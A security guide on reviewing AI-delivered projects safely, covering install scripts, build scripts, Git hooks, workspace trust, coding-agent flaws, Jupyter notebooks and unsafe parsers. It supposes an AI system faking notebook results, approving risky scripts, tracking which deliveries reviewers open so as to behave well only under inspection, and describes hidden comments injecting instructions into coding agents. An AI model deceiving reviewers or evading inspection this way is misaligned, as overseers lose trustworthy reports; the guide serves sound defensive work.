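pnpm also doesn't strictly enforce its delay by default. Kochan writes in *pnpm 11.0* that pnpm won't select a package version until it is a day old. But according to pnpm's release notes, if pnpm does end up with a version less than a day old, by default it adds that version to a list of exceptions and continues.

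The new defaults mainly protect developers from other people's packages. When an AI system delivers a whole project, the most suspicious code is in the project itself, and npm and Yarn still run the project's own install scripts. According to Yarn's manual, these scripts are "assumed to be safe if you're running an install within them". That assumption is reasonable for a developer working on their own project but wrong for a reviewer.

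Approvals for dependencies' scripts are also part of the project. npm stores them in package.json, and pnpm stores them in pnpm-workspace.yaml. An AI system that writes a project can write these files too, and it might approve a script just because the project didn't work without it. Reviewers should read the list of approved scripts before they install anything. In a Yarn project, they should also look for the yarnPath setting, which specifies the copy of Yarn to run. Yarn ignores this setting if the reviewer turns on ignorePath.

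### Rust code that runs while someone reads it

Rust's package manager, Cargo, downloads packages as source code and compiles them on the user's machine. Downloading a package doesn't run its code, but compiling it can.

A build script is a program, usually called build.rs, that Cargo compiles and runs before it compiles the rest of the package. Developers often use one to find or compile a C library. A procedural macro is a function that the compiler runs while it processes source code. It takes part of the program and returns new code, which the compiler adds to the program. For example, a macro can take the definition of a data structure and write the code that converts the structure to JSON.

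`cargo check` looks for errors in code without producing a finished program, but it still runs build scripts and macros because the compiler can't check code that a macro hasn't generated yet.

Opening a project in a code editor, even just to read it, may also run the author's code. Many editors use a language server, a background program that finds definitions, suggests completions and underlines errors. The usual one for Rust is rust-analyzer. Its manual, *Security*, states that it "assumes that all code is trusted" and runs build scripts and procedural macros by default.

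Rust-analyzer would still be unsafe for untrusted projects with build scripts and macros turned off. According to its manual, settings files in the project can replace the Rust compiler with any other program, and nobody has properly audited one of rust-analyzer's core libraries for memory safety. JetBrains' *Project security* describes similar risks in RustRover, a Rust editor that asks users whether they trust a project when they first open it.

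Rust's developers have discussed running build scripts and macros in a sandbox. In the forum thread *Build Security*, Justus suggested experimenting with optional sandboxing. One reply said that the main obstacle was building a sandbox, not convincing people that Cargo needed one. In an April 2026 post (copied in *Build Security*, 2026), another participant worried that an incomplete sandbox would give users a false sense of security. They also pointed out that people expect running untrusted code to be dangerous, but don't expect viewing it to be.

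Ruby projects have the same problem as Rust projects. Shopify's *Security* page for its Ruby language server compares opening a project to running `bundle install`, which installs the project's dependencies. A reviewer who only needs to read the source can use a plain text viewer without a language server.

### Defences and what they leave open

| Defence | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
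|---|---|---|
| Downloading the archive from the registry's website and unpacking it | Build and install code | Flaws in the unpacking program, and compiled files that are hard to read |
| Installing only wheels | Build code from the package and its dependencies | Code that runs on import or when Python starts |
| Disabling install scripts | Commands that run during installation | Code that runs when someone uses the package |
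| Using a lock file with hashes | Files that have changed since someone recorded their hashes | Files that were already malicious |
| Waiting before accepting new releases | Malware that someone finds during the wait | Malware that nobody has found yet |

pip's *Secure installs* recommends two of these together: accepting only wheels, with the option `--only-binary :all:`, and requiring hashes, with `--require-hashes`. The first option has to cover every package. Veracode notes that a wheel may depend on a package that is available only as a source distribution, and installing just one of those brings back the risk of running code. With the option on, pip refuses to install such a package, and the reviewer can then decide whether to build it in a sandbox.

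For an AI-generated JavaScript project, `--ignore-scripts` is better than npm 12's default because it also stops the project's own install scripts. But the University of Cambridge's *How to configure and use package managers securely* warns that a compromised package can still do harm when a program uses it. The malicious startup file in LiteLLM, for example, came in a wheel and needed no install script.

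A lock file records the exact version of every package a project uses. To be secure, it also needs a hash, or fingerprint, of each file. When hashes are required, pip calculates the hash of each file it downloads and stops if it doesn't match. The expected hashes must come from the user's own lock file. PyPI also puts hashes in its download links, but according to pip's documentation, these don't protect against tampering, because an attacker who could replace a file on the server might also replace its hash.

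PyPI warns that `pip freeze`, which many people use to record their packages, doesn't produce a secure lock file because it lists versions without hashes. A version number doesn't always identify a single file, since a release can contain several, and maintainers could once add new ones years later. LWN's *PyPI now rejects new files after 14 days* reports that PyPI stopped allowing this after the attacks on LiteLLM and Telnyx, another Python package.

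Reviewers should check lock files as carefully as the rest of a delivery. Yarn has a "hardened mode" that compares a lock file with the registry's information, and its developers recommend it for contributions from untrusted people. Scanners can also misread lock files. A pnpm lock file can contain two documents, and pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* warns that a tool that reads only the first will report no dependencies or vulnerabilities and show no error.

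A release delay, three days in PyPI's examples, works because people often find malware in popular packages quickly. PyPI quarantined the malicious Telnyx release 3 hours 42 minutes after the upload, and acted faster on the LiteLLM releases in March, so even a one-day delay would have protected people from both attacks. But someone still has to notice the problem during the delay. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from concerned users, and fewer people could send such reports if everyone waited three days. Security companies that scan new releases would still find some malware, but they might miss kinds that can only be detected when the package is used.

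A delay also holds back security fixes. PyPI recommends using a vulnerability scanner alongside it and allowing urgent updates through early.

### Packages that an AI system has just written

Hashes and delays help with public packages because other people use and examine the same files. A matching hash shows that the reviewer has the same file as everyone else who recorded that hash, and a delay gives those people time to find problems.

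When an AI system has just written a package, a hash or signature can help ensure that people later install the version the reviewer checked, but it doesn't reveal harmful code that the AI system put there. Waiting three days doesn't reveal it either, because nobody else has a copy to examine in the meantime.

Both defences are still worth using for the project's public dependencies, as long as the reviewer sets the rules. If the AI system wrote the lock file, the hashes only confirm that the reviewer is getting the packages the system chose. A reviewer can compare those hashes with the registry's and apply a release delay from their own settings, which would have excluded the altered Cline release in February.

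The reviewer has to read the code in the new package itself that would run during installation. In a Python project, this includes pyproject.toml, setup.py and any build program in the folder. In a JavaScript project, it includes the scripts in package.json and any files they run. In a Rust project, it includes build.rs and the procedural macros. The reviewer can then build the package in a sandbox.

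If the build produces a wheel, the reviewer should unpack it and check its contents before anyone installs it elsewhere, because the build program can add files that were not in the source code.

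## Opening a project folder in Git, editors and coding agents

A reviewer who wants to read a project's build files before running them usually opens the project folder in a code editor or a coding agent (an AI program that reads and changes code and runs commands for its user). Both do more than display the files in the folder.

### Settings that name programs

Project folders often contain settings that tell tools which programs to use for building, testing, formatting and version control. Teams like this because everyone gets the same setup. But a tool may run a program named in these settings as soon as someone opens the folder.

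*Workspace Trust* (Dias, 2021), a blog post about Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code), gives the example of a linter, a program that points out likely mistakes in code. If a project contains its own copy of the linter, the editor may load that copy instead of the one the user installed, and a small edit is enough to start it. Language servers that run build scripts are another example.

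Some security tools can also run code from the projects they inspect. Snyk's VS Code extension, which looks for vulnerabilities, may start package managers such as pip or Maven to list a project's dependencies. Snyk's *Visual Studio Code workspace trust* warns that a scan may therefore run code on the user's computer, so the extension checks whether the user trusts the folder before scanning it.

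### Cloned and copied repositories

Git, the program most developers use to record the history of their code, keeps that history in a hidden subfolder called .git. This subfolder also holds the project's Git settings and its hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at certain moments, such as just before recording a change. According to Git's manual, some settings and hooks can make Git run any shell command.

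The risk depends on how the folder reached the reviewer. Cloning a repository with Git copies the files and their history but not the settings and hooks. The manual therefore describes cloning an untrusted repository and looking through its history as "generally safe". Unpacking a ZIP file or copying a folder from a shared drive can bring along the whole .git subfolder, including its settings and hooks. The manual says it is not safe to run Git commands in such a folder, with no exception for commands that only report information.

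| Part of the project | What it can contain | Does a clone include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Git's settings and hooks | Commands for Git to run | No |
| VS Code's settings folder | Build tasks, and paths to programs such as linters | Yes, if the author committed it |
| A coding agent's settings files | Permissions and startup commands | Yes, if the author committed them |

(To commit a file is to record it in the project's history.)

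An AI system that has worked in a folder may have changed anything in it, including the .git subfolder, which holds Git's settings. A reviewer who receives the folder itself also receives those settings. Cloning the repository instead avoids this, but the clone will still contain the other settings files in the table.

By default, Git won't run in a repository owned by a different user account. Users can list exceptions, but according to Git's *safe.adoc*, Git reads the list only from protected settings, so an untrusted repository can't add itself.

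Git's ownership check helps people who share a computer, but it does little for someone who receives a ZIP file. The unpacked files belong to the person who unpacked them, so they pass. The Git manual lists this case as a limit of the check. An AI system running under the reviewer's own account would also create files that pass.

For a copied folder, the manual recommends first making a clean copy with `git clone --no-local`. Git restricts which settings and hooks can run while it reads the original, but the manual still warns of "some risk" because the part of Git that reads it has a large attack surface. The safest option, according to the manual, is to serve the original from an account with few permissions.

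### Workspace Trust in VS Code

VS Code added Workspace Trust in version 1.57, in 2021. The editor opens a folder in Restricted Mode, which is meant for reading, until the user trusts the folder. The current VS Code documentation, *Workspace Trust*, describes the effects.

| Feature | In Restricted Mode |
|---|---|
| Reading and editing text | Works |
| AI agents | Off |
| Terminal | Blocked, because a shell can run code from the folder it starts in |
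| Build tasks and debugging | Blocked until the user trusts the folder |
| The folder's own settings | VS Code ignores a set of risky ones, such as paths to programs |
| Extensions | Off, unless their developers have declared that they support Restricted Mode |

The developer of a Visual Studio Code extension can declare full, limited or no support for untrusted folders. With limited support, the extension turns off its riskier features, and the developer can list settings for which VS Code will ignore the folder's values. For example, the built-in PHP extension won't let an untrusted folder choose the program that checks PHP code. If the developer declares nothing, the extension stays off unless, like a colour theme, it contains no program of its own. VS Code's *Workspace Trust Extension Guide* tells developers to consider whether their extension treats anything in the folder as code.

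These declarations depend on the developers' judgement, and users can override them. According to the documentation, Workspace Trust also can't stop a malicious extension from ignoring Restricted Mode. A reviewer should therefore open untrusted folders in a copy of VS Code with few extensions, all from known publishers.

Trust can also cover more than the user intended. A user who trusts a folder also trusts everything inside it, including projects added later. VS Code automatically trusts some environments, such as a running Docker container that the user connects to. If a reviewer puts a delivered project in a container and attaches VS Code to it, the project opens without Restricted Mode, so only the container limits what the project's code can do.

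### The coding-agent disclosures of August and September 2026

Command-line coding agents also ask the user whether to trust a folder before starting work. In August and September 2026, the company Manifold Security showed that several agents could run commands from a folder before the user had answered.

The August disclosure concerned a feature of Cursor's command-line agent that gives the agent a fresh copy of the project, to keep it away from the developer's working files. Mascellino (2026), in *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust*, reports that preparing this copy ran a command from a file in the project, before the trust prompt and outside the sandbox, even if the user had explicitly turned the sandbox on. Cloning the project gave no protection because the file was committed like any other.

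Manifold reported the flaw on July 20. On July 23, Cursor released a version that moved the command behind the trust prompt. Six days later, it closed the report as "informative", meaning the report had no security impact. According to Manifold, Cursor reasoned that the user had to open an attacker's repository and that the report did not show a way to bypass workspace trust. Cursor published no advisory, and Manifold said the command still ran outside the sandbox after the update.

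Manifold replied that cloning repositories is the product's purpose, and that Cursor had treated a similar flaw as a vulnerability in 2025. Manifold has the better argument. A trust prompt exists to protect people who open unfamiliar repositories, and it can't protect them from a command that runs before it appears. Without an advisory, users of older versions may not know they need to update.

On September 1, Manifold published eight flaws in seven agents. *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) explains that coding agents run Git at startup to check which branch the project is on and which files have changed. During this check, Git could run a program named in the folder's own Git settings, with the user's permissions, outside the agent's sandbox and without asking for approval. In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, this happened before the user accepted the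 trust prompt, and in Qwen Code, before the user logged in.

Exploiting these flaws required a copied folder with its Git data intact, because a clone would not have included the settings. *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog post, collects the vendors' responses.

| Agent | Vendor's response | Status in early September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI) | Published three advisories | Fixed |
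| Goose | Acknowledged the flaw | Fixed in version 1.44.0 |
| Cursor | Closed the report as a duplicate | Fixed |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Closed both reports as duplicates | One flaw fixed in version 2.1.196, the other still open in 2.1.252 |
| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | Accepted the report | Not fixed in version 0.22.3 |
| Grok Build (xAI) | Closed the report as a duplicate of one it had called informative | Not fixed in version 1.0.13 |
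| Hermes Agent | Did not assess the report after six contacts | Not fixed in version 0.21.0 |

Vendors closed five of the eight reports as duplicates, so other people had probably found the same flaws independently, and an attacker could have found them too.

OpenAI's advisories describe three related flaws in Codex. The one in Debian's *CVE-2026-19592* affected both the command-line and desktop versions, while those in Mend.io's *CVE-2026-19590* (2026) and OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026) affected only the desktop version. According to all three advisories, an ordinary clone is not enough for an attack. For CVE-2026-19593, OpenAI advised users who had not yet updated to avoid opening attacker-supplied folders that still contained untrusted Git data. Users rarely know who is an attacker, so this advice is hard to follow, but a reviewer can apply it to every delivery.

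The fixes are in version 0.131.0 of the command-line tool, according to paddo, and the fix for the last flaw is in desktop versions 26.519.22136 for macOS and 26.519.21041 for Windows. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) credits Satoki Tsuji of Ikotas Labs with finding that flaw and says it was reported to OpenAI on June 2, three months before the advisory.

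OpenCVE rates the severity of this flaw at 9.8 out of 10, while OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026) lists 7.3 for a very similar flaw in both versions. The higher score is meant for attacks that need no action from the user, but here the user has to open the malicious folder, so the score probably overstates the danger. OpenCVE's record lists no known exploitation.

### Nothing from the folder before the answer

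A trust prompt protects the user only if the tool waits for the user's answer before acting on anything from the folder. Claude Code's earlier advisories show many ways to get this order wrong.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (October 2025) describes a bug that let Claude Code run a project's code before the user accepted the prompt. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (November 2025) describes a less obvious route. When Claude Code checked which version of Yarn was installed, Yarn read its settings from the project folder and could run code named in them. Claude Code's developers therefore had to consider what Yarn would read even during a seemingly harmless version check.

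In March 2026, OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* described a flaw in Claude Code that didn't depend on running a command first. Claude Code read its permission settings, some of them from the folder, before deciding whether to show the prompt, so a folder could stop the prompt from appearing. Action1's *CVE-2026-21852* describes another flaw that could leak a user's API keys, the codes that give access to a paid service, when the user opened a malicious project. Even a tool that starts no programs before the prompt can do harm if it contacts a server specified in the folder.

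Anthropic fixed these four flaws. It had also addressed the Git problem once before the September disclosure. According to paddo, Anthropic stopped Claude Code from using Git to check for changed files before the user approved the folder, and the security company Sonar then described the problem in April 2026. Manifold reported the same weakness in June.

VS Code had faced this problem in 2021. Version 1.57 introduced Workspace Trust, but the editor could still run Git operations before the user trusted the folder. Its developers fixed this in version 1.63.1 by blocking all Git operations until the user had granted that trust.

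According to paddo, Claude Code's later fix removes the dangerous settings on its list each time the agent calls Git. Like a scanner's list of dangerous names, this misses anything that isn't listed, and every new feature that uses Git has to repeat the removal. The flaw still open on September 1 was in a cloud review feature that did not remove one of the dangerous settings.

Waiting for the user's answer is the sounder design because it doesn't require a complete list of dangerous settings. But it offers no protection once the user says yes, while removing dangerous settings still gives some protection in a trusted folder. Developers of coding agents would benefit from using both.

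### Asking before the reviewer has read anything

Even when a prompt appears at the right moment, reviewers have to make a decision before they have been able to read the files. If they need to read the files to find out whether the project is safe, they can't know that when they open it.

Dias defends the prompt because it asks about the author rather than the code. VS Code can't detect whether code is malicious or where it came from, but users usually know whether they got a folder from their employer, a friend or a stranger. The single prompt also replaced separate warnings from different features, which had interrupted people repeatedly and still left gaps.

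VS Code's developers first tried to wait as long as possible before asking users whether they trusted a folder. The editor opened folders in Restricted Mode and showed a small notification, but people ignored it. In user studies, people thought they had broken the editor and spent their time trying to repair it. The developers therefore chose a large dialog that appeared as soon as a folder opened.

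Visual Studio Code's developers changed their minds in June 2026. As of version 1.126, new folders open in Restricted Mode with a banner, so that users can read the code before deciding whether to trust it (Visual Studio Code, 2026). The release notes describe the old dialog as an interruption that came before people could look at a folder's contents, so the developers have largely conceded the objection to it. They also removed a button for trusting the parent folder, because people could easily press it by mistake. It is unclear whether users will again think the editor is broken, although the banner is more visible than the first notification was.

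The editor Zed also starts every folder restricted, which Zed's *Worktree trust* says gives users a chance to review the project's settings. IBM's coding agent Bob still asks at the start. IBM's *Workspace trust* says that Bob asks before loading any of the project's configuration, and that a user who refuses can continue in a restricted mode. Asking before loading is the right order, and refusing causes the user little inconvenience.

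A prompt is harder to defend if it doesn't show what accepting it will do. The anonymous blog fixvibecode reports that Anthropic rejected a complaint about this, on the grounds that accepting the prompt means consenting to the project's whole configuration. The blog also reports that Google's Gemini CLI lists what is about to run and lets users refuse individual items. The source is weak, but a list of commands would clearly help a reviewer more than a general question about trust.

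Dias's argument also doesn't fit AI-generated files well. The reviewer knows which system wrote the files, but is checking them because knowing this isn't enough to trust them. The reviewer should therefore answer no to the prompt, at least until someone has read the settings files.

VS Code disables agents in Restricted Mode because text in the project could manipulate them, so a user who wants a second AI system to inspect the folder has to trust it first. A reviewer who wants an agent's help should run it in a sandbox that holds no credentials and not rely on the trust prompt for protection.

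Tools also save the user's decision to trust a folder. Bob prompts only once per folder, and Zed keeps the decision after a restart. If an AI system later delivers a new version into the same folder, the earlier approval may cover files that nobody has read. Each delivery should go into a new folder, outside any folder the reviewer has already trusted.

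## Notebooks and other rendered documents

AI systems often deliver data analysis as a notebook, a document that mixes text, code and results. The most common kind comes from Jupyter, an open-source project whose editor, JupyterLab, runs in a web browser. JupyterLab opens an unfamiliar notebook without prompting the user to confirm that they trust it, and uses fixed rules to determine which parts of the file it may display in full.

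### What a notebook file contains

Jupyter describes notebook files as simple JSON documents. At the top level, according to Jupyter's *The Notebook file format*, are a list of cells, some metadata and two version numbers. A cell holds either text, usually in the markup language Markdown, or code. A code cell also stores the output from the last time someone ran it. This one is adapted from an example by jupyter-format, a project that proposes another way to store notebooks:

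```json
{
  "cell_type": "code",
  "execution_count": 1,
  "metadata": {},
  "source": "print('Hello, world!')",
  "outputs": [
    {"output_type": "stream", "name": "stdout", "text": "Hello, world!"}
  ]
}
```

Opening the notebook displays the code and the stored greeting without running anything. JupyterLab sends the code to the kernel, a separate program that runs it, only when the user runs the cell.

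The notebook format does not require stored output to come from the code above it. If someone changed the stored text to "Goodbye", JupyterLab would display "Goodbye" under the same line of code until the next run. An AI system could likewise deliver a notebook that reports 94% accuracy for a model that was never trained. To check whether a stored result is real, a reviewer has to run the code in a sandbox.

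Outputs can also contain HTML and JavaScript, the scripting language of web pages, because interactive charts need them. A browser can run the scripts as soon as it displays the output, so Jupyter needs a rule for scripts that came with the file.

### Jupyter's trust model

The security documentation for Jupyter's server sets the goal that no code should run just because a user has opened someone else's notebook. Its test for a stored output is "Did the current user do this?"

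When a user runs and saves a notebook, Jupyter computes a signature from the notebook's contents and a secret key. It stores the signature in a database that only that user can write to. When the user opens a notebook, the server computes its signature and looks for a match in the database.

| Part of the notebook | No matching signature | Matching signature |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Appears as text | Appears as text |
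| Markdown cells | Jupyter removes scripts | Jupyter removes scripts |
| HTML in outputs | Jupyter removes scripts | Appears in full, and its scripts run |
| JavaScript in outputs | Does not run | Runs when the notebook opens |

A shield icon in JupyterLab's status bar shows a cross for an untrusted notebook and a checkmark for a trusted one, according to Jupyter's *Notebooks*. The user can trust the whole notebook with a command, or trust single cells by running them again. If any code cell remains untrusted, none of the outputs will be trusted the next time the user opens the notebook.

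A signature therefore records whose account produced the outputs, which is little evidence that they are safe. A reviewer who runs every cell and saves the notebook also approves any scripts that the code wrote into its outputs. If an AI system runs notebooks under the reviewer's account, its outputs can end up in the reviewer's signature database, much as its files would pass Git's ownership check. Jupyter lets collaborators share a database so that they can see each other's charts, but reviewers shouldn't share one with a system whose work they are checking.

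### From the page to the kernel

A script in an ordinary web page can do little to the computer that displays it, but a script in JupyterLab's page can start kernels, edit files and open terminals. The page's own buttons do these things by sending requests to the Jupyter server, and a script can send the same requests with the user's login. By default, Jupyter allows every logged-in user to make every type of request, and its documentation says that connecting to a kernel "generally means arbitrary code execution". Only the removal of scripts from untrusted outputs prevents a hostile notebook from running code when a user opens it.

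That removal has failed several times. On May 6, 2026, OSV's *GHSA-mqcg-5x36-vfcg* (2026) described a flaw in a feature that links buttons to JupyterLab's commands. JupyterLab left such buttons in untrusted outputs and ran their commands without checking whether the buttons belonged to its own interface. One click on a button that looked like a normal part of the notebook could run code or delete files. The user would see the code running and might stop it in time, but could miss the deletion. The advisory rates the flaw's severity at 8.6 out of 10 and offers ordinary users no workaround. Jupyter's *Security releases* announced the fixed versions, JupyterLab 4.5.7 and Notebook 7.5.6.

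According to a Jupyter advisory, an earlier flaw gave an attacker access to all the data a user could reach when the user opened a notebook with malicious Markdown cells or previewed a malicious Markdown file. The user didn't have to click anything inside the document. JupyterLab 3.6.8 and 4.2.5 and Notebook 7.2.2 fixed the flaw.

Some teams put the kernel in a sandbox and leave the Jupyter server outside. This protects them from the notebook's Python code but not from a script on the page, which might use the server to open a terminal. According to OSV, a terminal may have wider access than the kernels do. The server should be inside the sandbox too.

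### Static pages and live notebooks

Code-hosting sites offer a safer view of notebooks. GitHub's *Working with non-code files* says that the site displays them as static HTML, in which custom JavaScript charts don't work. GitLab's *Jupyter Notebook files* describes the same limit. For notebooks that need their scripts, GitHub suggests the website nbviewer. A copy of nbviewer's FAQ hosted by CASES at the University of Maryland says that the site displays saved inputs and outputs but does not execute notebooks. Scripts may still run on nbviewer's page, but browsers normally stop them from using the reviewer's login on another site, such as a Jupyter server.

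A reviewer can also convert a notebook to a web page with Jupyter's nbconvert tool, but the page can still run scripts. According to Jupyter's *Configuration options*, nbconvert leaves scripts in the page unless the user turns on the `sanitize_html` setting, and the page loads several script libraries from outside servers by default. With the `--execute` option, nbconvert runs the whole notebook before converting it.

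| Way of viewing | Does the notebook's own code run? | Do scripts in stored outputs run? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text editor | No | No |
| GitHub or GitLab | No | No |
| nbviewer | No | Possibly, away from the reviewer's kernel |
| Page made with nbconvert | Only with `--execute` | Yes, unless the user turns on `sanitize_html` |
| JupyterLab, untrusted notebook | Only when the user runs it | No, apart from flaws |
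| JupyterLab, trusted notebook | Only when the user runs it | Yes, with access to the kernel |

Visual Studio Code's Restricted Mode prevents notebook cells from running and hides rich outputs. The notebook tool marimo removes scripts from everything it shows before the first run.

In June 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-44727* described a flaw that made the converted page more dangerous than the live notebook. Jupyter Server can convert a notebook to a page and display it. Versions before 2.20 served that page from the same address as the live notebooks, without isolating it, and nbconvert had not removed the scripts. A script in a stored output could then reach the kernel. If a reviewer had opened the untrusted notebook normally, Jupyter would have removed the script. NIST's analysts rated the effect on confidentiality and integrity as low, which is hard to reconcile with their own record's description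 of code running in the kernel.

Attackers can also exploit flaws in the converter itself. OSV's *CVE-2026-39378* (2026) describes a flaw, fixed in nbconvert 7.17.1, in which a malicious notebook could make nbconvert copy files from the reviewer's machine into the finished page if image embedding was turned on. Anyone who received the page would also receive those files. Debian's *CVE-2025-53000* describes a Windows flaw, fixed in version 7.17.0, in which converting certain notebooks to PDF could run a script placed in the same folder. Reviewers should run the converter in a sandbox, from a folder that contains no other delivered files.

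### Web pages, images and office files

Other documents raise the same questions. The table covers what each is designed to do, leaving aside flaws in the viewer.

| Document | Can viewing it run code? | Can it contact a server? | Can it mislead the eye? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML in a browser | Yes, within the page | Yes | Yes |
| SVG opened on its own in a browser | Yes, within the page | Yes | Yes |
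| SVG shown as a picture in another page | No | No | Yes |
| Markdown, rendered | Not if the viewer removes scripts | Yes, to load images | Yes, by leaving text out |
| Office file with macros | Yes, if the user or the settings allow macros | Yes, through macros or linked content | Yes |
| Text in a terminal | No | No | Yes, through control characters |

SVG is a text-based image format that can contain scripts. Browsers ignore these scripts when a page shows the file as a picture but may run them when someone opens the file directly. NVD's *CVE-2026-73415* (2026) describes a JupyterLab flaw that depended on this difference. If a user viewed a malicious SVG in JupyterLab's image viewer and then opened it in a new tab, its script could run code on the server. Versions 4.5.10 and 4.6.2 fixed the flaw. Jupyter's *File and Output Formats* explains how to open an SVG in the text editor instead,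 which is better for unchecked files.

Ordinary picture formats have no scripts, but the software that reads them can still fail. In October 2026, Pillow, a popular Python image library, released version 13.0.0 to fix flaws in how it handles JPEG, TIFF and EPS files, some of which could allow commands to run (The Hacker News' *Critical Flaw in Python’s Popular Pillow Image Library Allows Code Execution* (2026)). The problem is partly due to the design of EPS files, which are programs in a language called PostScript.

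Macros are small programs inside office documents. Microsoft Office blocks them by default in files that Windows has marked as coming from the internet. A document that an AI system created on the reviewer's own computer may lack this mark, so the reviewer should disable macros. Even then, a file that triggers no warning may still run code. The Hacker News' *LibreOffice and OpenOffice Flaws Let Malicious Spreadsheets Run Code Without Macro Warnings* (2026) reports that malicious spreadsheets could run Java code in both programs if the user had Java enabled. LibreOffice has fixed the flaw.

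### Remote images

A Markdown file can include an image by giving its web address, and the viewer then fetches the image from that address, often without asking the user. Removing scripts doesn't prevent this, because loading an image doesn't require one. A sandbox may not prevent it either. According to the documentation for Plannotator, a review tool, HTML and SVG files in its sandbox can still make outside network requests.

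Whoever runs the server can learn from the image request when someone opened the file, and usually from which network. If each copy of the file has a different image address, they can also learn which copy was opened. An AI system would need access to the server's records to learn any of this, which a system with internet access might have. It could then find out which deliveries people open and which they approve unread. That information would be useful to a system that behaved well only under inspection.

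The server can also send a different picture later, so a reviewer may approve a report with one chart and a colleague may see another, even though the file and its hash have not changed. GitHub fetches images through its own server, which hides the reader's network address, but the picture can still change. Viewing the document with the network off is simpler. Any remote image then appears as a gap, and the reviewer can ask for the picture as a file.

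### Displays that differ from the file

A rendered document doesn't show everything in its source file. Markdown files can contain HTML comments, which most viewers hide. A person reviewing the rendered page won't see them, but a coding agent that later reads the file will, and it may take a comment as an instruction, as the AI system at Cline did with the title of a bug report. GitHub advises people to check changes to documents with embedded HTML in both the rendered and source views. A notebook cell's metadata can also make JupyterLab collapse the cell's code and show only its output.

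Viewing a file as plain text in a terminal does not remove all risk, because terminals treat some characters as commands to change colours, move the cursor or erase a line. If a reviewer prints a file with `cat`, these characters can overwrite part of the text on the screen. The pager `less` is better for an unfamiliar file because it shows most control characters as visible symbols by default.

Code editors have a similar problem with Unicode, the text-encoding standard, which includes invisible characters that switch the direction of writing for languages such as Arabic and Hebrew. In source code, these characters can make a line appear in a different order from the one the computer follows. Many editors and code-hosting sites now warn about these characters, which are rare enough in code that a reviewer can ask for an explanation of each one.

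None of these tricks runs code during the review, but they matter because approval applies to the whole file, including the parts the reviewer didn't see. If someone approves a script whose dangerous line never appeared on the screen, that line runs later, on a machine whose owner trusts the file because somebody checked it.

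## Data files whose parsers evaluate them

Projects also contain files that most people regard as plain data, such as settings, tables and arrays of numbers. Besides reading values from these files, some parsers evaluate expressions, build objects or fetch other files when the data includes instructions to do so. Even a CSV file, which is just comma-separated text, can include such instructions, because a spreadsheet program may treat a cell that starts with an equals sign as a formula.

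Python's `eval` and `ast.literal_eval` show the difference. Given the text `2+3`, `eval` treats it as an expression and returns 5. `ast.literal_eval` raises an error because it accepts only literals, which are values written out in full, such as `5` or `[1, 2, 3]`. Before Python 3.7, it also returned 5.

The sum is harmless, but `eval` would also run an expression that deleted a folder. According to the manual page for Python's *ast* module, `literal_eval` can't look up names or call functions, so it can't do this. The manual once described the function as "safe", but now calls that description misleading and doesn't recommend the function for untrusted data, because a fairly small input can use up the computer's memory or crash Python. If a program only needs a number, Fedora's *The Python Programming Language* recommends the even narrower `int` and `float` functions in place of `eval`.

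Other readers offer a similar choice between a powerful mode and a limited one.

| Reader | What a file may be able to make it do | Current default | Documented safe choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyYAML | Build Python objects and call functions | None, because the programmer has to name a loader | `SafeLoader` |
| Python's XML parsers | Fetch other files, or expand a short text into gigabytes | No fetching | The default, with an up-to-date parsing library |
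| NumPy's `load` | Unpickle objects | Refuses pickled objects | The default |
| Jinja2, for chat templates | Run Python code | Depends on the program that runs the model | `ImmutableSandboxedEnvironment` |

### YAML

Many projects store their settings in YAML, a text format. A tag in a YAML file can state a value's type, and PyYAML, a popular Python library for the format, adds tags that refer to Python classes and functions. PyYAML's guide to its loaders says that the library's author deliberately made it compatible with pickle. A file that looks like a list of settings could therefore make the original loader call any Python function.

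From PyYAML's first release in May 2006, its plain `yaml.load` function could run code in the files it parsed, and the documentation warned about this in bold type. Someone registered the behaviour as a vulnerability in 2017. The maintainers replied that the function worked as designed, and that they couldn't switch everyone to the safe loader because it handles only part of the YAML language. They decided to make programmers choose a loader. Version 5.1 printed a warning if a program didn't name one, and version 6.0, released in October 2021, made naming one compulsory.

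PyYAML has four loaders. `BaseLoader` returns every value as text. `SafeLoader` supports only a subset of YAML, and the maintainers recommend it for untrusted files. `UnsafeLoader` is the original loader. `FullLoader` reads the whole language and is supposed to prevent arbitrary code execution, but in July 2020 people found new ways to run code through it. The maintainers' guide still advises against using it on untrusted data, although the warning refers to version 5.3.1.

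Programs that used `FullLoader` inherited its flaws. One was docling-core, a library for handling documents. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1313*, a malicious YAML file could run code through docling-core on any machine with a PyYAML version older than 5.4. Docling-core 2.48.4 fixed this by switching to `SafeLoader`. A January 2026 CISA assessment, included in MITRE's *CVE-2026-24009*, found no exploitation but rated the technical impact as total.

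Updating PyYAML would also have helped, but OSV's entry says only that version 5.4 "supposedly" fixes the underlying flaw. Switching loaders is the better fix because it removes the feature. A reviewer should use `yaml.safe_load` in their own scripts and search the delivered code for other calls to PyYAML, because an AI system that writes a settings file often also writes the program that reads it.

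### XML entities

XML is a text format used in office documents, SVG images and many settings files. It lets an author define an entity, an abbreviation that the parser replaces with a longer text. An external entity takes its text from another file or a web address, so a parser that supports external entities may read a private file on the reviewer's machine and insert its contents into the document. No code runs, but if the review program quotes the document in its feedback, the file's author can see the private text.

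Python's XML parsers use a library called Expat, which by default doesn't open local files or network connections, according to Heimes and Brandl in *XML Processing Modules*. According to an earlier edition of Python's documentation, ElementTree reports an error when it finds an external entity, while minidom leaves the entity unexpanded. Parsers in other languages may have different defaults, so a reviewer who uses one should check them.

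Ordinary entities can cause trouble by referring to each other. For example, the first entity might stand for a three-letter word, the next for ten copies of the first, and so on.

| Levels above the first entity | Copies of the word | Size of the expanded text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 bytes |
| 1 | 10 | 30 bytes |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3 kilobytes |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 3 megabytes |
| 9 | 1,000,000,000 | 3 gigabytes |

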